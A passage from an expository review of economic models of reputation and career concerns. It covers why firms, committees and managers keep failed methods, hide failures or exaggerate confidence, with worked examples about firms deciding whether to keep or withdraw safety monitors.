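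After an honest exchange, A knows the value of both methods if the firms used different ones, but it still wants to protect its reputation. It follows two rules:

- If B also used Y, A keeps Y when its value is at least t_S.
- If B used Z, A keeps Y unless Z is better by more than t_D.

For moderate λ, the two thresholds satisfy

λ × [P(able | keeps) − P(able | switches)] = t_D = E[Z | both firms' hints and t_S] − t_S

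In the example with evenly spread values and π = 0.5, welfare is highest when t_S = 0.25 and t_D = 0. With λ = 0.5, the thresholds become roughly 0.07 and 0.27. A then keeps its own method, even knowing that B's is better, unless the difference exceeds 0.27. Switching would leave A with a reputation below 0.02, because almost every firm that switches under these rules had chosen the worse method. When λ reaches 1/π (2 in this example), A keeps Y whatever B tells it.

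### Global markets: why talk breaks down

A global market sees whether B adopts A's method, which changes what A wants B to believe. Suppose A started with Y and B with Z, and π = 0.5. A's reputation after the second period depends on both choices:

| | B switches to Y | B keeps Z |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps Y | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A switches to Z | 0.33 | 0 |

If both firms end up with Y, the market concludes that Y was better and that A chose well, through either ability or luck. If both end up with Z, the market concludes that A chose badly, which an able firm never does. If both firms keep their methods or both switch, the market learns nothing about which method is better, and A's reputation stays at 0.33, its level after the initial disagreement.

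If B moves to Y, A's reputation rises by 0.33 whatever A does. A's message can affect only B's choice, and A bears none of the loss if Y disappoints B. A therefore wants to praise Y whether Y's value was 0.9 or 0.1. If B believed reports of failure, no firm that had failed would send one. Every firm would send the most favourable report available, so B would learn nothing. Silence and faint praise cannot start an unraveling here, because a firm whose method worked cannot prove it.

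Even weak reputational concerns are enough to cause the breakdown. In the example with evenly spread values, firms that cared nothing for reputation could capture about 86% of the possible gain from learning through an honest exchange. Under a global market, even the smallest positive λ reduces this to about 67%, because firms that used different methods can no longer believe each other.

Since A learns nothing about Z from B, it compares Y with the average method. The two hints point in opposite directions and cancel out, so A's own experience tells it nothing about Z either. A keeps Y if

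y ≥ μ − λπ/(1 + π)

where y is the value of Y. If both firms started with the same method, each already knows its value and has nothing to learn from the other. They may report honestly, but the reports make no difference. Each firm still keeps a poor method too readily, because switching lowers its reputation.

The table compares the three situations for evenly spread values, π = 0.5 and λ = 0.5.

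| | Keeps Y if the other firm also used Y | Keeps Y if the other firm used Z | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that hears nothing | Y worth at least 0.20 | Y worth at least 0.20 | 46% |
| Local markets | Y worth at least 0.07 | Z better by no more than 0.27 | 66% |
| Global markets | Y worth at least 0.10 | Y worth at least 0.33 | 57% |

Even without credible messages, firms under a global market do better than isolated ones, because each learns from seeing which method the other chose. If both received the same hint, it is more likely to be right.

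Of the two later drafts, Swank and Visser made the stronger claim about the breakdown in the second. In 2010 they assumed only that A's reputation does not fall when either firm moves to A's method, and their formal result was that an equilibrium without informative messages exists. In 2013 they assumed that A's reputation rises in such cases, and stated that this equilibrium is the only one.

Swank and Visser illustrate their model with the European Union's open method of coordination, under which member states compare policies, name and shame weak performers, and decide for themselves what to adopt. According to Swank and Visser, observers generally feel that countries exaggerate the success of their own policies and adopt few new ones. The model predicts this pattern when markets are global and each agent decides for itself. However, the example does not test the model, because a policy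 that works in one country may well fail in another, which the model rules out. Governments may therefore have good reasons to keep the policies they have.

### When less communication raises welfare

Welfare can be higher under global markets than under local ones, even though firms talk honestly under local markets and tell each other nothing useful under global ones. Swank and Visser call this result striking in the published abstract. The abstract of their May 2010 draft does not mention it, although that draft already contained the condition for it.

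The result concerns firms that care a great deal about reputation. Under local markets a firm stops responding to anything it learns once λ reaches 1/π. Under global markets the corresponding limit is μ(1 + π)/π. The second limit is higher when

μ(1 + π) > 1

If this condition holds, there is a range of λ in which only firms under global markets still abandon bad methods. If it fails, local markets do better at high λ, as they always do at low λ. Because π is below 1, the condition requires the average method to be worth more than half as much as the best possible one. No symmetric distribution of values, including an even spread, meets it.

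The condition compares two effects of moving from local to global markets. Firms stop reporting honestly, which lowers the most that A can expect to gain by switching. After an honest report, A might know that Z is better by a full 1, but without one it can expect no more than μ. But A also loses less reputation by switching, because customers in a global market can compare firms. In a local market, customers who see A drop its method infer that B tried something different and did better, neither of which they knew before. At the limit where firms stop switching, A would lose its whole reputation of π this way. Customers in a global market already know that the firms disagreed and have already lowered their estimate of A to π/(1 + π), so A has less left to lose.

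The table shows the size of these effects when π = 0.5 and methods either fail, with values very close to 0, or work, with values very close to 1. Its entries are shares of the possible gain from learning.

| Methods that fail | μ(1 + π) | Local, λ = 1.7 | Global, λ = 1.7 | Local, λ = 2.1 | Global, λ = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 1.20 | 75% | 75% | 0% | 75% |

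The condition fails in the first row. Suppose λ = 1.7, A's method has failed and B's has worked. Under a local market, B says that its method worked, and A would gain 1 by switching. A's reputation would fall from 0.55 to 0, which would lower its payoff by 1.7 × 0.55 ≈ 0.94. This is less than the gain, so A switches. Under a global market, A cannot believe B and expects only 0.5 from the other method. Switching would lower A's payoff by 1.7 × 0.33 ≈ 0.57 through lost reputation, which is more than the expected gain, so A keeps a method that it knows has failed.

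The second row meets the condition. With λ = 2.1 and a local market, A again hears that B's method worked, but by switching it would now lose 2.1 × 0.5 = 1.05, more than the 1 it would gain. A therefore ignores an honest report that could have saved it from a failed method. Under a global market, A hears nothing it can believe, but it knows that four in five methods work. It switches because it expects to gain 0.8, more than the 2.1 × 0.33 = 0.70 it would lose. The missing 25% in these cases comes from pairs in which B made the same mistake as A, so neither firm tried the method that worked.

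Swank and Visser's explanation, given in their introduction, is that a decision based on less information reveals less about the decision-maker's ability, so he has less reason to distort it. The isolated firm fits this explanation. With evenly spread values and λ = 0.5, switching lowers an isolated firm's reputation by 0.38, compared with 0.55 for a firm that has heard an honest report. The drop is smaller because an isolated firm may be switching away from the better method after it turned out poor, while a firm that knows both values switches only if it picked the worse one.

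In the comparison between local and global markets, however, the benefit seems to come from what the market observes, not from the firms' silence. Suppose firms could be made to tell the truth while a global market still compared them. In the example, a firm with a failed method would then know that it could gain 1 by switching and would lose only 0.57 or 0.70, so it would switch in every cell of the table. Letting the market compare firms leads them to stay silent, and the condition identifies when the benefit of comparison outweighs the harm from that silence.

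The reversal also requires extreme concern for reputation. At λ = 2, raising a firm's reputation from 0 to 0.5 is worth as much to it as replacing the worst possible method with the best. That might describe a manager whose job depends on the market's opinion, but it fits less naturally with a company that bears the full loss from a method that does not work.

### Handing both decisions to a centre

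A centre that cares only about the value of the methods has no reason to keep one that has failed. It chooses the method it expects to be better and imposes it on both firms, tossing a coin if the firms' reports give it no reason to prefer either. But it depends on the firms for information, and each firm wants its own method chosen.

Completely honest reports are impossible under either kind of market if the firms used different methods. If the centre believed every report exactly, A could claim that Y was worth 0.01 more than it was. The claim would change the decision only if Z's value lay within that gap. A would then use a method worse by less than 0.01 but gain a fixed amount of reputation. Every firm has this incentive, so exact figures cannot be credible.

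Firms can still send a rough ranking. If A exaggerates a lot, the centre may impose Y on A as well as on B, and A would have to live with a bad method. This gives A a reason to admit a serious failure, which it lacked when its message affected only B. Each firm in effect places its method in one of several intervals, as in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. At the boundary a_r between two intervals, a firm is indifferent between the higher and the lower rank:

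λ × (reputation gained if its method is chosen) = E[Z | a_(r−1) ≤ Z ≤ a_(r+1)] − a_r

If values are evenly spread, each interval is wider than the one below it by twice the left-hand side. Under a global market with π = 0.5 and λ a little over 0.25, the left-hand side is about 0.1 and firms can convey three ranks: below 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and above 0.47. The centre therefore learns the value of a failed method more precisely than that of a successful one.

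If both firms used the same method, their interests coincide and they can jointly steer the centre's decision. They send one message when they want the method kept and another when they want it dropped, using the threshold that suits them both.

#### Local markets

Under local markets, giving the decisions to a centre replaces exact reports with coarse ones. Swank and Visser show that the reports carry no useful information at all once λ reaches

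μ(3 + π²)(1 + π)/(4π²)

The obstacle is that having its method chosen helps a firm's reputation even if the centre has learned nothing. Suppose the centre tosses a coin to choose between the firms' methods when they differ, and changes nothing when they match. A local market that sees firm A switch can infer that the firms' methods differed, since A would otherwise have kept method Y. With π = 0.5, A's reputation is 0.54 if it keeps Y and 0.33 if the centre makes it switch. A firm that cares enough about this difference of 0.21 will always promote its own method.

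Whether firms or the centre should decide then depends on how much firms care about reputation and on how good methods usually are. For high λ, leaving decisions with the firms gives higher welfare if

1/μ > (3 + π²)(1 + π)/(4π)

and a centre does better if the inequality is reversed. With π = 0.5 the right-hand side is about 2.44, so firms should decide if the average method is worth less than about 0.41. If μ = 0.3, for example, a centre receives no useful information once λ exceeds 1.46, while firms that decide for themselves continue to act on each other's reports until λ reaches 2.

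An even spread of values does not satisfy the inequality, so the centre does better at high λ. Even with this spread, Swank and Visser found numerically a middle range of λ in which firms do better on their own. In their 2010 draft, they gave the inequality only as a sufficient condition for decentralised decisions to do better.

#### Global markets

Under global markets, a centre makes useful communication possible where there was none. If the firms used different methods, they send the centre some information for any finite λ, because the reputation a firm can gain by promoting its own method shrinks as the reports become less informative. A global market already knows that the firms disagreed. If the centre then chose by tossing a coin, the market would learn nothing more about either firm from the choice, and A would gain no reputation from having Y chosen. With nothing to gain from praising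 a bad method, A would rather warn the centre about it.

The simplest version has two ranks, "poor" for values below a and "good" for values above it. Writing F(a) for the chance that a method is worth less than a, the boundary satisfies

λ × [4π/(1 + π)] × F(a)[1 − F(a)] = μ − a

For evenly spread values and π = 0.5, this gives:

| λ | Firm reports "poor" below | Reputation gained if its method is chosen |
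|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

At λ = 2, firms deciding for themselves under a global market would ignore everything they had learned. With a centre, they still admit that a method is bad when it is worth less than 0.15. But the result guarantees only that some information gets through, which can be very little. At λ = 10, a firm reports any method worth more than 0.04 as good, so the centre hears about only the worst failures and captures about 8% of the possible gain from learning.

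In a second equilibrium, which is always possible, firms send meaningless messages and the centre ignores them. In the 2013 draft, Swank and Visser argue that if the centre was about to toss a coin, a firm could break this equilibrium by admitting that its method was worse than average. The centre should believe the firm, because the firm would gain no reputation by lying and would want to be believed. The 2010 draft does not contain this argument.

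Swank and Visser conclude in the published abstract that a centre outperforms decentralised decisions whenever markets are global. The 2013 proof shows why this holds for every λ, even if firms use only two ranks. A centre makes no difference when the firms started with the same method, but when they started with different ones, it reduces the reputation at stake, so firms abandon a bad method more readily.

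Letting the market compare firms therefore ends communication between firms that make their own decisions, but sustains communication between firms and a centre.

Swank and Visser therefore recommend that, as patients and authorities find it easier to compare doctors and hospitals, panels of medical experts should have the authority to impose standards. This recommendation relies heavily on the centre being impartial. Swank and Visser acknowledge that a real centre may favour one method, perhaps because its own name is attached to it, and they leave the effects of such bias to later work. They also say the experts on these panels tend to identify with particular practices, so impartiality is hard to assume in their own example.

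### What the results depend on

The breakdown in communication between firms depends on messages that nobody can check. Swank and Visser expect much the same pattern if firms held verifiable evidence that others could not be sure they had. Firms under local markets would show everything, while those under global markets would withhold bad news from each other. They would report some of it to a centre, more often when a failure matters greatly to the value of the method and less often when it would badly damage the firm's reputation. Swank and Visser discuss these incentives but do not solve a separate model for this case.

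With only two firms, opposing hints cancel exactly and both methods look equally good before the firms compare results. If a third firm had also chosen Y, the market would initially favour Y, and A's experience with Y would again provide information about Z. B would also receive messages from firms other than A. Swank and Visser do not analyse this case, so their formulas do not show how communication changes in an industry with many firms.

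The model also omits harm to anyone other than the two firms, and A bears none of B's losses. Both omissions matter when a failure can cause an accident. If a failed method hurts outsiders, a firm that keeps using it to protect its reputation does more damage than its own payoff reflects, and the ranking of local and global markets could depend on the kind of failure each leaves in place.

If an accident at B would also harm A, A has a reason to be honest with B even under a global market. With π = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, A gains 0.17 in reputation by persuading B to adopt Y. If Y is worthless and B's own method is worth 0.8, B would lose 0.8 by adopting Y. A would prefer to warn B if A bore more than about a fifth of that loss.

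## Which kinds of visibility distort behaviour

In the two-firm model, outsiders see which method a firm uses but never find out how well it works. Mutual fund investors are in nearly the opposite position because they see the return every year but the holdings only occasionally. Prat asks what an employer should want to know about someone who is building a reputation, and finds that seeing the consequences of a decision is useful, but seeing the decision itself can make the decision worse.

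### Seeing a decision and seeing its result

Suppose A's managers review proposed monitors and approve or reject each one. Half the monitors are sound and half are faulty. Half the managers are able, though nobody knows which. Each manager receives a private hint about the monitor. Able managers always recognise a sound monitor, but the faults are of a new kind, so even able managers can only guess at them. Less able managers always guess. The managers care only about their reputation with A, and A eventually learns whether each decision was right. The probabilities come from Prat's example.

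If every manager follows the hint, 80 reviews turn out like this:

| | Able managers | Less able managers | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a sound monitor | 20 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Approves a faulty monitor | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Rejects a sound monitor | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Rejects a faulty monitor | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |

When a manager's hint points to a fault, it is right in 20 cases out of 30. If A sees both the decision and the result, the manager can expect a reputation of (2/3 × 0.50) + (1/3 × 0) = 0.33 from rejecting the monitor and (2/3 × 0.50) + (1/3 × 0.67) = 0.56 from approving it. The manager therefore approves a monitor that is probably faulty, because A expects an able manager to approve it. Every manager with the same hint reasons this way, so the hints have no effect on the decisions.

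If A learns only whether the decision was right, a right decision gives a manager a reputation of 0.60, because able managers made 30 of the 50 right decisions in the table. A wrong decision gives 0.33. (Prat's 2005 draft has 0.40 here, apparently a slip that does not affect the argument.) Managers can then improve their reputation only by being right, so they follow their hints.

Seeing the decision hurts A in two ways. It worsens what Prat calls discipline, because managers decide correctly 50% of the time instead of 63%. It also worsens what he calls sorting, because everyone approves everything and A learns nothing about who is able. In earlier models of career concerns, extra information could make people work less hard, but it still helped employers identify the able ones.

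Managers conform only if one hint is much better news about ability than the other. Let r be the chance that a manager recognises a sound monitor and e the chance that a manager mistakes a faulty one for sound, with subscript 1 for able managers and 0 for less able ones. If sound and faulty monitors are equally common and a hint of soundness is the better news, managers follow their hints in full view of A when

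(e₀ − e₁)/(r₁ − r₀) ≥ [πe₁ + (1 − π)e₀]/[πr₁ + (1 − π)r₀]

The left-hand side measures how much ability helps with faulty monitors compared with sound ones. In the example, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 0.67. If able managers caught 75% of faulty monitors, both sides would equal 0.50 and managers would be just willing to follow their hints. A would then do best to watch the decisions too, because doing so would not change how its managers behave and A would learn more about them.

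When the condition fails, A does better by promising not to look at the manager's decision. The promise is hard to keep because, once the manager has followed a hint, A can always learn more about the manager's ability from the decision.

Managers also conform more when A learns the results less often, because only the fear of being proved wrong deters them from conforming. If A always learns the result in the example, managers follow their hints as long as A sees no more than about 29% of decisions. If A learns the result only half the time, the limit falls to about 15%. Prat infers that decisions should not become public before their consequences do, and notes that Swedes have no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it. He also cites evidence that American pension funds earned less than mutual funds, even though pension clients monitor their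 managers more closely and discuss strategy with them. This fits his theory, but the funds may differ in other ways.

When a firm withdraws a safeguard, customers may notice at once but never learn whether the safeguard would have failed. A manager who keeps a doubtful safeguard avoids attention, at least until something goes wrong.

### Committees that close ranks

Groups often make such decisions. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007), an earlier paper by the economists who built the two-firm model, studies a committee whose members want to look competent. In the simplest version, two members decide whether to implement a project or keep the status quo. Each has a private hint, as reliable as the firms' hints in the two-firm model, and they can compare hints before voting. The project loses money on average, so it is worth implementing only if both hints are favourable. Outsiders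 see the decision but not the hints or the result.

Conflicting hints again mean that at least one member is less able. Outsiders cannot see the conflict, but they know that a committee judging the project on its merits alone would implement it only after two favourable hints. A rejection could follow two unfavourable hints or a conflict. If two-thirds of members are able, implementation gives each member a reputation of 0.77 and rejection gives 0.61.

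Committee members who care enough about this difference in reputation sometimes implement a project when their hints conflict, even though they expect it to lose money. As committees do this more often, implementation becomes weaker evidence that the members agreed, so the difference in reputation shrinks until it only just compensates for the expected loss.

Concern for reputation favours whichever decision seems to require agreement, which here is the unconventional one, launching a new monitor. A committee that would otherwise launch a monitor only when its members agreed therefore has a reason to launch it even when they disagree. If withdrawing a monitor required agreement instead, the same concern would favour withdrawal.

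Members also have a reason to hide disagreement in public. Open disagreement would show that someone on the committee is less able, which hurts the member who won the argument as well as the one who lost it. In the working-paper version, Visser and Swank (2005) quote Frederick Schultz, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve: "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public." Dissents made up only 8% of votes on the Federal Reserve's policy directives between 1966 and 1996, and Visser and Swank cite research suggesting that members disagreed more often than their votes show.

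Committee members can also hide bad news from one another, and those who care most about reputation have the strongest reason to play down evidence against a project. Visser and Swank (2005) illustrate this with the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, where CIA officials who had developed the plan exaggerated its chances and doubters in the White House kept quiet. Requiring unanimity to implement a project protects the public if members cannot distort their information, because it gives the decisive vote to whoever cares least about reputation. The rule may backfire if they can, since members who expect to lose the vote may misreport what they know.

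### A laboratory test

*Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (Renes and Visser, 2024) tested a simplified version of the committee model on 282 people, most of them students of economics or business. Half formed two-member committees that decided whether to implement a project. Implementing it gained 110 points or lost 120, with equal chance, and rejecting it gave zero. The other half acted as evaluators. Without seeing the project's result, they estimated the chance that each member had received high-quality information, and they earned more when their estimates were accurate.

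The experiment varied how members were paid and what evaluators saw. In some sessions, the average estimate from four evaluators, on a scale from 0 to 100, counted towards a member's pay. In others, members earned only what the project yielded and did not know that anyone would assess them. Evaluators saw either the committee's decision alone or the decision and a statement from each member, ranging from "very doubtful" to "very confident".

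Members exaggerated their confidence when assessments affected their pay. They said they were very confident 71% of the time, compared with 28% when assessments did not affect pay, and expressed doubt 3% of the time instead of 8%. Evaluators partly allowed for this. Saying "very confident" rather than expressing doubt raised a member's assessment by about 33 points when pay was not at stake, and by about 22 points when it was.

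Implementation also looked better than rejection in every version, as the theory predicts. The table shows the average difference, holding members' statements constant where evaluators saw them. The last column shows how many bits of information about a member's ability evaluators could have learned from everything they saw. Removing all doubt about ability would take about 0.92 bits.

| Assessments affect pay | Evaluators see statements | Points gained by implementing | Information about ability (bits) |
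|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2.7 | 0.054 |
| No | Yes | 5.3 | 0.091 |
| Yes | No | 9.7 | 0.005 |
| No | No | 14.8 | 0.004 |

The prediction about distorted decisions failed. With conflicting hints, committees should have implemented the project about a third of the time if assessments affected their pay, and never otherwise. In fact, they implemented it about equally often in both cases. Some members whose pay did not depend on assessments seem to have liked the gamble, since rejecting the project ruled out any gain. When committees whose pay did depend on assessments could not make statements, implementing on conflicting hints lost them 5 points on average but raised their assessments by almost 10. They would have gained by always implementing, but they did not always do so.

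*Markets Assessing Decision Makers and Decision Makers Impressing Markets* (Renes and Visser, 2019), an earlier draft, reported more distorted decisions when committee members could not make statements. The published version, which includes sessions from 2023 that completed the design, does not confirm this. It also provides little evidence that committees deliberately presented a united front, because only two explicitly discussed the importance of doing so.

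Members' statements gave evaluators at least ten times as much information as decisions alone, even when members had a reason to exaggerate. The theory had predicted that statements made under that incentive would be uninformative. This is some reason to ask developers how confident they are in a safeguard as well as whether they have approved it. However, the members were students choosing from five answers, and a company with lawyers and a communications department may be better at hiding its doubts.

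Renes and Visser describe two experiments on making the discussion itself public. In Fehrler and Hughes (2018), transparency stifled the exchange of information in meetings and made members unwilling to change their minds. In Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2023), whether secrecy or transparency was better depended on how members differed in ability and bias.

Secrecy can also distort behaviour. Levy (2007), in *Decision Making in Committees*, examined how transparency and voting rules affect members who care about their reputation. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, cite her work for the finding that opaque procedures can push members towards biases they already hold. Closed meetings may therefore encourage a safety committee to discuss a failure frankly, but they can also make it easier for members to keep a failed safeguard they already favoured.

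### When failures stay on the record

Outsiders often see successes more reliably than failures. Scientific journals, for example, tend to publish positive findings. Some now offer Registered Reports, in which they accept a study based on its design before anyone knows the result, so studies that find no effect are published too. *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, a preprint by Lukyanov (2025), examines how making failures more visible in this way affects an expert choosing between a safe project and a risky one.

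He first considers the case where failures survive in the record as often as successes, and the safe project reveals nothing about ability. If an expert's career value rises in a straight line with reputation, career concerns create no caution at any level of reputation, because the possible gain from success and the possible loss from failure balance on average, as they did for the 100 firms in the running example. Caution grows with reputation only if each further gain in reputation is worth less than the one before, and experts with better reputations become bolder if each further gain is worth more.

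Suppose instead that every success survives but only a share s of failures does. Let career value equal reputation, and let p₁ be an able expert's chance of success. Lukyanov's formula then implies that choosing the risky project changes the expert's expected career value by

−π(1 − p₁)(1 − s)

Making failures more visible reduces caution most among experts with high reputations. Lukyanov proves this for cases where the safe project reveals nothing about ability, the safe project's visibility stays fixed, and career value is nearly linear in reputation. In the running example, where able agents succeed 80% of the time, an expert with a reputation of 0.90 loses 0.18 by taking the risk if no failures survive, while an expert with a reputation of 0.50 loses 0.10. Both losses disappear when every failure survives.

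The result also assumes that a failure that does not survive has a career value of zero, as if it had ended the expert's career. This makes a visible failure better for the expert than a lost one. The assumption may fit a researcher who has nothing to show for two years of work, but it does not fit a firm that buries a failed test and keeps its customers.

If a buried failure left reputation unchanged because nobody noticed it, the effect on risk-taking would reverse. If every failure were buried, the expert at 0.50 would gain 0.10 by taking the risk, and the expert at 0.90 would gain about 0.04. Making failures visible would remove those gains and discourage risky projects. Whether publishing failures encourages risk-taking therefore depends on how much an unpublished failure damages people's reputations. Lukyanov proposes a test using journals that adopt Registered Reports at different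 times. He predicts that authors with high reputations will take on more risky projects and succeed in a smaller share of them.

A high reputation can produce caution even when every completed project has a visible result. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), another preprint, models an expert who privately knows how likely a risky project is to succeed. At the success rates in the running example, an expert with a reputation of 0.25 gains on average by recommending any project with a better than even chance of success. The required chance rises to 60% at a reputation of 0.50 and 76% at 0.90, because outsiders already expect that success rate from an expert with that reputation. In this model, caution rises with reputation if a higher reputation increases the loss from failure relative to the gain from success, as it does in this example.

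### Confidential vetoes as insurance

An organisation can see when a recommended project fails, but not the value of a good project that nobody proposed. Lukyanov and colleagues show how this discourages advisers from proposing projects, even when they otherwise share the organisation's goals. Their paper is a preprint that they have since revised.

In one numerical example, an organisation wants advisers to recommend any risky project with at least a 50% chance of success. Neither the organisation nor the advisers know which advisers are able, and recommending the safe option leaves an adviser's reputation at 0.50. If advisers follow the organisation's wishes, a successful recommendation raises reputation to 0.56 and a failed one lowers it to 0.40. The average recommended project succeeds 62.5% of the time, so the average reputation after a risky recommendation is still 0.50. But an adviser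 whose project has only a 50% chance expects a reputation of 0.48 and so prefers the safe option. Without extra pay, advisers therefore recommend only projects with at least a 52.5% chance of success.

The cheapest way to encourage them is to compensate advisers after a failure. This compensation goes more often to people with doubtful projects, whose behaviour the organisation wants to change, while a success bonus goes mostly to people with strong projects, who would have recommended them anyway. In the example, compensation for failure costs about 39% less than a success bonus with the same effect. A promise not to demote someone whose approved project fails can serve the same purpose as cash.

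Confidential internal review can provide some of this protection. Suppose a reviewer vetoes some bad projects before launch and never vetoes a good one. If outsiders learn of a veto, it damages the adviser's reputation as much as a failed launch, because both show that the adviser recommended a bad project. If the veto is confidential, outsiders see only that nothing was launched, so they cannot tell whether the adviser recommended a bad project or the safe option. If the reviewer catches 5% of bad projects, an adviser's reputation after a confidential veto stays just below 0.50 instead of falling to 0.40. Advisers who chose the safe option lose a little reputation, because outsiders suspect them of having had a project vetoed.

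Disclosing vetoes therefore makes good advice more expensive, but only while advisers still need encouragement to take worthwhile risks. A better reviewer protects advisers from more failures and eventually makes them too bold. The organisation then has to pay them to hold back, and confidentiality can become the more expensive policy. At the organisation's preferred level of risk in the example, advisers no longer need encouragement once a reviewer catches about 5% of bad projects under confidentiality, or about 7% under disclosure. Most reviewers worth employing would presumably catch more than that. Lukyanov and colleagues therefore do not claim that secrecy is better in general, and they warn that the original distortion might reverse if advisers knew their own ability.

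Even where the result holds, it concerns secrecy towards outsiders, because the organisation itself sees every veto and can learn from it. A confidential veto may make A's engineers more willing to propose a new monitor, but B does not learn about the fault the reviewer found.

In most of these models, nobody can disclose a failure directly, so candour in the last column of the table mainly means acting on bad news or letting others see it.

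| What outsiders observe | What the agent does | Candour about failure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a decision was right, but not the decision | Follows private evidence | Rises |
| The decision as well, when one choice looks much abler | Makes the choice expected of an able person | Falls |
| A committee's decision only | In theory, sometimes acts as if members agreed; the experiment found no extra distortion | Falls in theory |
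| A committee's decision and its members' statements | Exaggerates confidence when assessments affect pay | Falls, but outsiders learn more than from the decision alone |
| Failures as often as successes | Takes more risks if an unseen failure would be costly, and fewer if it would cost nothing | Rises, because the record includes failures automatically |
| Internal vetoes | Proposes fewer worthwhile risks, while advisers still need encouragement | Rises towards outsiders, but advisers expose fewer doubtful projects to review |
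| No internal vetoes | Proposes more risks | Falls towards outsiders, but reviewers see more doubtful projects |

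## Hiding a failure by carrying on or by not looking

A can hide its monitor's failure by continuing to use the monitor, much as Swank and Visser's firms keep poor methods to protect their reputations. Those firms make that choice only once, whereas a real developer can reconsider every day, and its customers grow more confident the longer it keeps using the monitor.

### How long a failed project runs

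Halac and Kremer (2016), in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, model a manager who runs one project and can abandon it for good at any moment. At first nobody knows whether the project is good or bad. Either kind earns a small steady income, but a bad one also suffers occasional losses that only the manager sees. Since a good project never suffers them, a single loss tells the manager that the project is bad. The market sees only whether the project is still running. At each moment the manager receives

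income or loss from the project + R × P(good | what the market has seen)

where R is the value of having everyone believe the project is good. Welfare counts only the project's own income and losses.

A manager who has seen no loss becomes more optimistic over time and has no reason to quit. Only managers who have seen a loss ever quit, so the market treats quitting as proof of failure and the manager's reputation falls to zero, whenever he does it. If managers quit at the first loss, the market's belief in a project that is still running rises with time t:

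P(good | still running) = g / [g + (1 − g)e^(−bt)]

Here g is the initial chance that the project is good and b is the rate at which losses hit a bad one.

In Halac and Kremer's numerical example, 60% of projects are good. If their unit of time is a year, a project earns 0.75 a year, but a bad one also suffers a loss of 1 about 1.8 times a year, so a bad project loses 1.05 a year on average. The manager's reputation is worth R, which is 1.2 here, times the market's belief that his project is good. At the start that is only 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 a year, so he would quit after a loss. Once the market's belief reaches 0.875, his reputation is worth 1.05 a year, and from then on he carries on even if he learns that the project is bad.

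This happens after about ten months. Out of 100 projects, 40 are bad, and by then managers have abandoned 31 of these and will keep the other 9 whatever happens. The market knows this, so it learns nothing more from seeing a project continue, and its belief that the project is good stays at 0.875. But it does become surer that some managers are hiding losses, which Halac and Kremer compare to the build-up to a banking crisis.

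Whether managers quit a bad project depends on R, how much they care about reputation. In the example, they always quit promptly if R is below 1.05 and never quit if it is above 1.75. They carry on forever only if losses stay private. If some losses become public, a manager keeps a bad project only until the first public loss.

### Why optimism makes it worse

Halac and Kremer show that concealment can increase when more projects are good, even though there are fewer failures to hide. If 80% of projects are good instead of 60%, the market's belief starts higher and reaches 0.875 sooner, so managers have less time in which they would still admit a failure.

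| | 60% of projects good | 80% of projects good |
|---|---|---|
| Time until managers stop quitting | 0.86 years | 0.31 years |
| Bad projects abandoned, per 100 projects | 31 | 9 |
| Bad projects kept, per 100 projects | 9 | 11 |
| Value lost per project through late quitting | 0.025 | 0.057 |

Welfare is still higher with better projects, but more of the possible value is lost. This holds only for intermediate values of R. If managers care so much about reputation that they never quit, better projects mean fewer bad projects for them to keep.

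Public information about quality can also do harm. Suppose 70% of projects are good, and an outside assessment at the start either raises this estimate to 80% or lowers it to 60%, with equal probability. The average loss from late quitting rises from 0.037 to 0.041. Managers still keep 10 bad projects in 100 on average, but the resulting losses begin sooner. An assessment that revealed quality perfectly would remove the problem, since nobody would learn anything from the manager's decision. Halac and Kremer therefore question whether it is always beneficial to publish banks' stress-test results, which estimate how the banks' loans would perform in a downturn.

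A monitor resembles these projects because it seems to work until an unauthorised action gets through. A favourable but inconclusive outside evaluation could therefore make A slower to withdraw the monitor. This is a reason to make such evaluations more accurate. Information about the lapses themselves doesn't raise the same concern, because it would limit how long A could hide them.

### When no news is bad news

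Many research projects, by contrast, cost money until a breakthrough arrives, and the manager grows more pessimistic the longer none comes. Quitting shows only that there has been no breakthrough so far, so it damages reputation less than admitting a loss does.

Managers still continue too long. If everyone without a breakthrough quit on the date best for welfare, the market would assume that anyone still working a day later had succeeded, so every manager would want to stay the extra day. In Halac and Kremer's equilibrium, managers without a breakthrough instead drop out at random times, all after that date, and the market's belief in those who remain gradually rises.

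Higher expected quality can reduce the distortion in this case because more projects succeed before the date they should stop. Even imperfect public information always raises welfare, partly because it helps managers choose when to stop.

Reputation concerns can cut projects short as well as prolong them. *Reputation Concerns in Risky Experimentation* (Chen, Ishida and Suen, 2019) models agents who know their own ability and whose breakthroughs are public. When the reward for a breakthrough depends on reputation, able agents quit too early and less able ones persist too long. As less able agents drop out, those who stay and succeed look more able, which encourages the remaining less able agents to continue.

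### Loans that banks roll over

A bank whose borrower cannot repay has a choice like the manager's. It can end the loan and record a loss, or lend the borrower enough to keep up the payments. Rajan (1994), in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, argued that bank managers with short horizons consider their reputation when they choose credit policies, and that their choices depend on what other banks do. As *Portfolio and financing adjustments for US banks* (2017) explains, his theory assumes that a bank can disguise its earnings for a short time, and that investors give more attention to managers' ability in normal times than in recessions, when they expect every manager to do badly.

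Halac and Kremer build the second assumption into an extension of their model, where a project such as a loan is good only if the manager is able and the economy is strong. Suppose half of managers are able. If a strong economy was 50% likely, admitting a bad loan lowers a manager's reputation from 0.50 to 0.33. If it was 90% likely, his reputation falls to 0.09, because investors are less likely to blame the economy for the failure. Managers therefore have the most reason to hide bad loans during a boom.

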